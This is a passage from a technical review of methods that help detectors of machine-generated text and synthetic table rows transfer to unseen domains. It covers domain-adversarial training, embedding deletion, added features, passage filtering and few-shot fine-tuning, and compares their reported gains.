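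Recall at a threshold of 0.5 can also fall faster than AUC. DistilBERT's recall on HC3 fell from 99.5% to 67.5% after heavy rewriting, while its AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.857. Part of the lost recall comes from the threshold, because many of the rewritten texts scored below 0.5 but still above most human texts.

Kindji and colleagues tested reordering table columns, which doesn't affect the datum-wise detector, but they didn't systematically study missing values or deliberate alterations. Missing values are worth testing first because they are common in real data, and some files mark them with question marks. When a detector is trained on noisy rows, "???" appears only in the synthetic examples, so the detector might well flag a genuine record just because it has a blank field.

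## Which training methods improve transfer, and by how much?

Training on labelled examples from the new domain gives the largest measured gain, and raised one text detector's accuracy from 73% to 92%. Methods that use no data from the new domain usually add two or three points on average, but often make some individual transfers worse.

The size of a gain also depends on the detector it starts from. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several specialised detectors with a plain RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same data, and the plain RoBERTa usually did as well or better. On FAID, a benchmark that sorts academic writing into human, machine and mixed texts, the detector built for the benchmark classified 62.8% of texts correctly in a domain absent from training, while the plain RoBERTa classified 72.7% correctly. A method that adds a few points to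 a weak detector can therefore still leave it less accurate than a plain fine-tuned model.

### Training a detector to forget the table

Domain-adversarial training tries to stop a detector from encoding which domain an item came from. Kindji and colleagues applied it to their datum-wise transformer, which summarises each row of a table as a vector of 192 numbers. They treated each training table as a domain and called the method table adaptation. It works as follows:

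1. One output layer uses the row's vector to predict whether the row is synthetic.
2. A second output layer uses the same vector to predict which table the row came from.
3. Training adjusts each output layer to make its own prediction as accurate as possible.
4. Training adjusts the transformer to make the first prediction easier and the second harder.

Let $L_{\text{det}}$ be the loss (cross-entropy) on the real-or-synthetic prediction and $L_{\text{table}}$ the loss on the table's name. The transformer then minimises

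$$L_{\text{det}}-\lambda L_{\text{table}},$$

while the second output layer minimises $L_{\text{table}}$. A gradient reversal layer does both in one pass. It sits between the row's vector and the second output layer, passes the vector forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pushes the transformer to hide which table a row came from, with no push at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$, hiding the table may improve the transformer's training objective more than detecting synthetic rows does. With eight equally large training tables, for example, hiding the table completely raises $L_{\text{table}}$ from near 0 to $\ln 8$ (about 2.1), whereas perfect detection lowers $L_{\text{det}}$ only from $\ln 2$ (about 0.7) to 0.

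For this reason, the weight usually starts at 0 and rises during training. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal in 2015 with a schedule that reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training. Kindji and colleagues found this too aggressive because training often stopped after a few epochs. They switched to a cosine schedule, which rises much more slowly at first. A standard cosine curve reaches only about 0.02 after a tenth of training.

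The table shows results on unseen tables. The first two rows are published averages over three groups of test tables, and the other two are estimates of the highest accuracy possible at each AUC.

| | Without table adaptation | With table adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Best accuracy if scores are roughly normal | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Highest accuracy the AUC allows | 0.67 | 0.69 |

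The last row assumes that a higher score always means a row is more likely to be synthetic. Under that assumption, accuracy on balanced data can't exceed the AUC.

With adaptation, both estimates of the best possible accuracy rise by about 2 points, while the actual accuracy rises by 7. About five of the seven points therefore seem to come from scores that fall more evenly on either side of 0.5, and only about two from better ranking. The estimates are rough, since the actual accuracy of 0.66 is higher than would be possible if the scores were normally distributed. The 7-point gain is also about as large as the standard deviation between test groups, which was 0.08 without adaptation and 0.05 with it.

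Better-placed scores are still useful to an auditor, who usually can't reset the threshold. Table adaptation improves the placement using only the training tables.

After adaptation, the transformer still retained information about which table each row came from. The XGBoost probe identified the correct table 99% of the time before adaptation and 89% of the time afterwards. One likely reason is that the output layer used in training is linear, while XGBoost can find non-linear patterns. The transformer may have learned only to make the table undetectable to a linear classifier.

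Kindji and colleagues also measured the average distance between the tables' mean vectors, which fell by 81%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean more forgetting than the probe found, because the distances were tiny to begin with ($3.3\times10^{-5}$ on a scale from 0 to 2), and XGBoost could identify the table almost perfectly at that starting distance.

### Deleting parts of an embedding

In 2024, Kuznetsov and colleagues tried to remove domain-specific information directly, using three kinds of deletion. Before any deletion, their detector, a logistic regression on RoBERTa's averaged output vectors, had a mean balanced accuracy of 73.0% when trained on one of M4's five English domains and tested on the others.

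**Pruning.** This method sets the output of all the attention heads in one of RoBERTa's 12 layers to zero. Pruning the first layer raised the average to 76.0%, the best result of the three methods on these domains, but the changes for individual pairs of domains ranged from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 18.9. The choice of layer was also based on the transfer results. Averaged over all 12 layers, pruning gained only 0.7 points.

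**Concept erasure.** They chose a linguistic property, such as a sentence's top-level grammatical structure, and found the directions in the embedding that a linear classifier would need to predict it. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the new embedding is

$$\hat z=z-Pz.$$

No linear classifier can then predict the property from $\hat z$ better than a constant guess. Erasing sentence structure raised the average to 75.1%.

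Coordinate selection trains a detector on one domain, deletes one embedding coordinate at a time and checks the effect on a second domain. It then swaps the two domains and keeps the coordinates that did well in either direction. This raised RoBERTa's average on M4 to 74.5%.

Coordinate selection also produced the study's most impressive result, raising the average for BERT embeddings from 82.4% to 92.1% on a smaller corpus with three domains. However, the researchers had used two of those domains to choose the coordinates, so this isn't a clean test on unseen domains. When they chose coordinates on one corpus and tested on another, transfer was generally no better than without deletion.

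A larger embedding model gave the same improvement without any deletion. The logistic regression scored 92.2% on embeddings from Phi-2 and 92.8% on those from MiniCPM, two models that generate text. Deletion raised these scores by about a point at most, and pruning MiniCPM's first layer lowered its score to 77.3%. Some of the hardest transfers stayed below chance with nearly every method.

### When forgetting the domain deletes useful signal

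Both approaches assume that information about the domain only misleads a detector. But a cue can be useful only in combination with the domain. Suppose a detector sees two tables, and its only cue is the number of decimal places:

| | Real rows | Synthetic rows |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | 2 | 4 |
| Table B | 4 | 6 |

A detector that can tell tables A and B apart classifies every row correctly. Without that distinction, its accuracy falls to 75%, because it has to guess whether a row with four decimal places is a synthetic row from A or a real row from B. If a new table resembles A, it still has to guess about these rows, whereas a detector that kept the distinction can apply A's rule.

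Forgetting the domain is even more harmful when the domains contain different shares of synthetic items. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the vectors have the same distribution in both domains. The detector must then flag the same share $f$ of the items in each. If the true shares of synthetic items are $p_A$ and $p_B$, its error rate is at least $|f-p_A|$ in A and at least $|f-p_B|$ in B. Together, the error rates are at least

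$$|p_A-p_B|.$$

Kindji and colleagues avoided this problem by making every table half synthetic, which an auditor might not be able to do. The first version of the study presented the method as a way to adapt to unlabelled target data, so an auditor could use the suspect table as an extra domain. But if that table is entirely genuine and the training tables are half synthetic, the detector's error rates on the training tables and the suspect table must add up to at least 0.5. A detector that made no errors on the training tables would then flag half the rows of the genuine table. The published version describes a safer use, training the detector without any rows from the test tables.

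In terms of the Ben-David bound, domain-adversarial training shrinks the distance between the domains but can raise the error of the best joint classifier.

Kuznetsov and colleagues found that erasing the information needed to spot errors in sentence structure, such as swapped words, worsened transfer to new generators. They concluded that a detector needs this information, whereas the meaning of individual words mostly supplies domain-specific cues.

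*DEER* (2025) trains separate modules for patterns specific to one domain and patterns shared across domains. A router chooses which modules to use for each text. It is trained with reinforcement learning to choose modules that lead to a correct verdict, rather than to match the text to the domain it most resembles. Accuracy was an average of 2.26 points higher than that of earlier detectors on unfamiliar datasets and 1.35 points higher on familiar ones. A method that only deleted domain information would be more likely to lose accuracy on familiar data.

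Other methods leave the information in place but make it less reliable. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) adds random Gaussian noise to RoBERTa's embeddings and trains the detector on both the clean and the noisy versions. Unlike the noise that Kindji and colleagues added to synthetic rows, this noise affects both classes, so the detector can't use it as a shortcut to tell them apart.

### Training on several domains

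Training on several domains should weaken shortcuts, because a cue that works in only one of them helps less. Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Textual Authenticity*, tested a detector called T5LLMCipher this way. They trained it on four of M4's five English domains and tested it on the fifth, with the same five language models writing the machine texts in both. The best version works in three steps:

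1. The encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a pre-trained language model, turns each text into a vector. The researchers did not train this part.
2. An added network transforms the vectors. Training pulls two texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart, until the gap between them reaches a set margin.
3. The detector finds the five training texts closest to the new one and gives it the label that most of them have.

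The table gives F1 scores for the machine-written class, with and without the second step.

| Held-out domain | Without the added network | With it |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 64.9 | 75.4 |
| Peer reviews | 72.0 | 87.0 |
| Reddit | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| WikiHow | 54.2 | 76.4 |
| Wikipedia | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| Average | 67.0 | 80.6 |

About 48% of the texts in the study's main test set are machine-written, so labelling every text machine-written would give an F1 of 64. The version without the added network is therefore barely useful, and the score of 80.6 is less impressive than it looks. Bethany and colleagues didn't train a version on just one domain, so the study doesn't show how much the extra domains helped.

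On four other datasets, where the domains and the generators were both new, the best version averaged 68.1. Half of those texts are machine-written, so labelling every text as machine-written would score 66.7. A version trained to name the generator of each text scored 73.3, which suggests that generator labels can help when both the domain and the generator change.

More recent results suggest that the choice of source domains matters more than their number. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each of four benchmarks and tested it on all four. The table gives the AUCs.

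| Trained on | Domains in the benchmark | IntelLabs | FAID | MIRAGE | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.752 | 0.533 |
| FAID (academic texts) | 2 | 0.949 | 0.997 | 0.828 | 0.551 |
| MIRAGE (mixed) | 5 | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.605 |
| MAGE (mixed) | 10 | 0.931 | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.982 |

MAGE has the most domains, and its machine texts come from 27 language models. But the detector trained on it transferred worst to IntelLabs and FAID, and ranked in the middle on MIRAGE. The detector trained on MIRAGE transferred best, although it was trained on only 1,000 texts. The benchmarks differ in generators and size as well as domains, and Shen and colleagues used a larger RoBERTa for MAGE and MIRAGE, so the table can't isolate the effect of adding domains.

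The researchers also trained a detector on nine of MAGE's domains and tested it on the tenth. At a 1% false positive rate, it still caught far fewer machine-generated texts there than on the domains it was trained on. When they pooled several benchmarks for training, a large gap remained on the one held out. They conclude that more source data alone won't close this gap.

Choosing a better source domain can matter more than adding a training method. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Chinese text, training on news instead of answers improved the score by 7.5 points. Qing and colleagues, also using Chinese text, found that answers were often a better source than film reviews, which are more stylised and opinionated. However, a user can't easily tell which source is best without labelled texts from other domains.

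### Adding linguistic features

Mady and colleagues, in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, combined a fine-tuned transformer with measurements of the text:

1. They computed 62 features for each training text, including readability scores, vocabulary diversity and perplexity.
2. They kept the 30 features that best separated human from machine texts in the training corpus, HC3 PLUS.
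3. A small network gives each of the 30 features a weight, which can differ from text to text, and condenses the result into 128 numbers.
4. The detector joins these numbers to the transformer's own 768 and makes its prediction from both.

The fairest measure of the gain compares BERT with and without the features, with the threshold fixed on HC3 PLUS. Average balanced accuracy on M4's five domains rose from 79.6% to 81.9%. It rose by 6 points on abstracts, 2.6 on Wikipedia articles, and less than 1.5 on each of the other three domains. Across the five random seeds mentioned earlier, a similar detector's M4 average had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If BERT varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so some of the 2.3-point gain could be luck.

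The study's headline result, 85.9% on M4, comes from DeBERTa with the features, but the study didn't test DeBERTa without them for comparison. The average over domains and seeds was lower, at 83.2%. The features don't guarantee better transfer, since on a third corpus, the AI Text Detection Pile, the same detector had an AUC of 0.815, while plain BERT had 0.876.

The selection step may be part of the problem. It chooses the features that best separate the classes in the source domain, which favours shortcuts. The linear detector in the earlier two-cue example similarly gives most of its weight to the cue that later disappears. The coordinate search by Kuznetsov and colleagues favours shared cues because it checks each deletion on a second domain. However, it needs labels from two domains, while Mady and colleagues needed labels from only one.

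Readability may be a cue that domains share. The readability features alone gave 83.2% on M4, matching the five-seed average with all 30 features. Removing them from the full set caused a 1.65-point drop, the largest for any category. The difference in reading ease also had the same direction in all three corpora Pudasaini and colleagues compared.

### Filtering out human-like passages

Some passages in a machine-written text, such as "Thank you for your letter", could just as well come from a person. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, improve detectors by ignoring such passages. Their method runs the same detector twice:

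1. Split the text into passages of a few sentences each.
2. Score every passage with the detector.
3. Delete passages that score below 0.01, up to a maximum share of the text.
4. Join the remaining passages and score the result.

During training, the method alternates between filtering the texts with the current detector and updating the detector on what is left. It can also work without retraining. It takes less than twice as long to run as the original detector.

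The researchers give a theoretical reason for the gain. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a machine text's sentences follow the human distribution, and the others come from a distribution at a distance $\delta$ from it. If sentences are independent, the number of sentences that the best possible detector needs to reach an AUC of $\epsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

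Detection requires about twice as many sentences when 30% of them are human-like as when none are. Removing a share $\alpha_s$ of human-like sentences from every text multiplies this requirement by $1-\alpha_s$. The theory therefore predicts a modest gain from filtering, such as 10% fewer sentences when 10% are filtered out.

Wu and colleagues trained detectors on ChatGPT's texts and tested them on texts by six language models. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 0.5%, averaged over the six models.

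| Detector | Essays | Essays, filtered | News | News, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-D | 54.6% | 60.4% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| OpenAI-D | 70.3% | 81.8% | 74.2% | 82.6% |
| MPU | 83.8% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| RADAR | 84.9% | 87.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Filtering helped the weaker detectors most. Deleting passages at random lowered ChatGPT-D's recall to 50.8% on essays and 74.5% on news, so the gain doesn't come from shortening the text. Each test set has about 250 human texts, so a false positive rate of 0.5% allows only one false positive. The exact recall therefore depends heavily on one or two unusual human texts, although the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

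These gains come from tests on new generators rather than new domains. Wu and colleagues ran one cross-domain experiment, from essays to Reuters news, in which filtering helped in most cases, but they report this only in a chart.

Filtering may help less in a new domain because it relies on the detector to recognise human-like passages, which the detector may fail to do there. Shen and colleagues found that their detectors often gave human texts from unseen domains a near-certain machine score. Few passages in such texts score below 0.01, so the texts would still be wrongly flagged after filtering. In a domain where machine text scores too low, filtering could instead remove the passages that reveal it as machine-written. According to the theory, if 30% of a machine text is human-like, a light filter does more harm than good unless it removes nearly two human-like sentences for each sentence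 it removes by mistake.

### Using a few labelled examples from the new domain

Training on labelled data from the new domain helps most because the detector can learn which cues still work there. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their plain RoBERTa further on the labelled validation texts that FAID provides for its unseen domain. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 91.5%, closing about 90% of the gap to the 93.7% it reached on familiar domains. When the generators were also new, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 88.2%.

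They also tried to reduce the number of labels needed, with a technique called first-order MAML. It uses the source domains to practise adapting:

1. Take one source domain and update the detector on a few labelled texts from it.
2. Measure the updated detector's errors on other texts from the same domain.
3. Adjust the original starting point so that the same small update would have worked better.
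4. Repeat with other domains, then update on a few labelled texts from the real target domain.

Adapting the detector changes only a small set of added parameters, which limits the risk of memorising a handful of texts. Shen and colleagues then combined the adapted detector with the original, weighting them by confidence for each text. On MAGE's held-out domains, both the adapted detector and the combination recovered some, but not all, of the recall lost at a 1% false positive rate.

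*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) suggests how few examples might be enough. It trains detectors on small samples from DetectRL, a benchmark of abstracts, news, stories and reviews, and tests them on the same benchmark. The table shows accuracy by number of labelled examples ("shots"), with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Detector | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
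| RoBERTa | 86.1% ± 1.0 | 99.4% ± 0.6 | 95.5% ± 6.7 |
| REACT, the study's own detector | 99.5% ± 0.6 | 99.8% ± 0.3 | 99.7% ± 0.1 |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 88.4% ± 0.1 | 88.5% ± 0.5 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |

REACT trains against an attacker that improves along with it. Plain RoBERTa does almost as well with 64 examples. RoBERTa's lower score at 128 examples has a large standard deviation, so at least one run probably went badly. A user who trains only once risks getting a run like that.

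These detectors had no source domain, so the experiment doesn't measure adaptation. It suggests that a user with 64 representative labelled texts could avoid the transfer problem by training a detector from scratch. Getting representative texts is the hard part, which the experiment didn't test because its training and test texts came from the same benchmark and the same language models.

Changing only part of the detector takes even fewer examples. The detector in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) represents each class by the average of its texts' style embeddings. To handle a new language model, the researchers generated as few as 25 texts with it and used them to update the machine-text average, without retraining. This substantially improved detection of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. But a new domain also changes human writing, so the human-text average would need updating too, which requires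 texts known to be human.

### What each method requires

Every method needs labelled data from at least one source domain. The table lists what else each method needs and the best available measure of how much it improves transfer.

| Method | Additional data needed | Gain in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Table adaptation | Labelled rows from several tables, with the table names | AUC 0.67 to 0.69, accuracy 0.59 to 0.66 |
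| Pruning a layer | Texts from a second domain to choose the layer | 73.0% to 76.0% at best |
| Coordinate selection | Labelled texts from a second domain | 73.0% to 74.5% on M4 |
| Several source domains | Labelled texts from each | Average F1 of 80.6, with no single-domain comparison |
| Linguistic features | None | 79.6% to 81.9% for BERT |
| Filtering passages | None | Better in most cases, without exact figures |
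| Fine-tuning on the target | Labelled texts from the target domain | 72.7% to 91.5% |

The percentages come from different corpora and mix accuracy with balanced accuracy, so they aren't a ranking of the methods. Still, the method in the last row is far ahead, and it is the only one that needs labels from the target domain.

A teacher who pairs old student essays with chatbot versions would come close to meeting that requirement. The false positive rate would be more trustworthy than the recall, because the human examples are the right kind of text but students may use a different chatbot. An auditor could do the same for tables by training generators on a past version of the table known to be genuine and labelling their output synthetic. The detector would then be familiar with the table, but even on familiar tables, the datum-wise transformer had an AUC of only 0.72 when the generators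 were well tuned.
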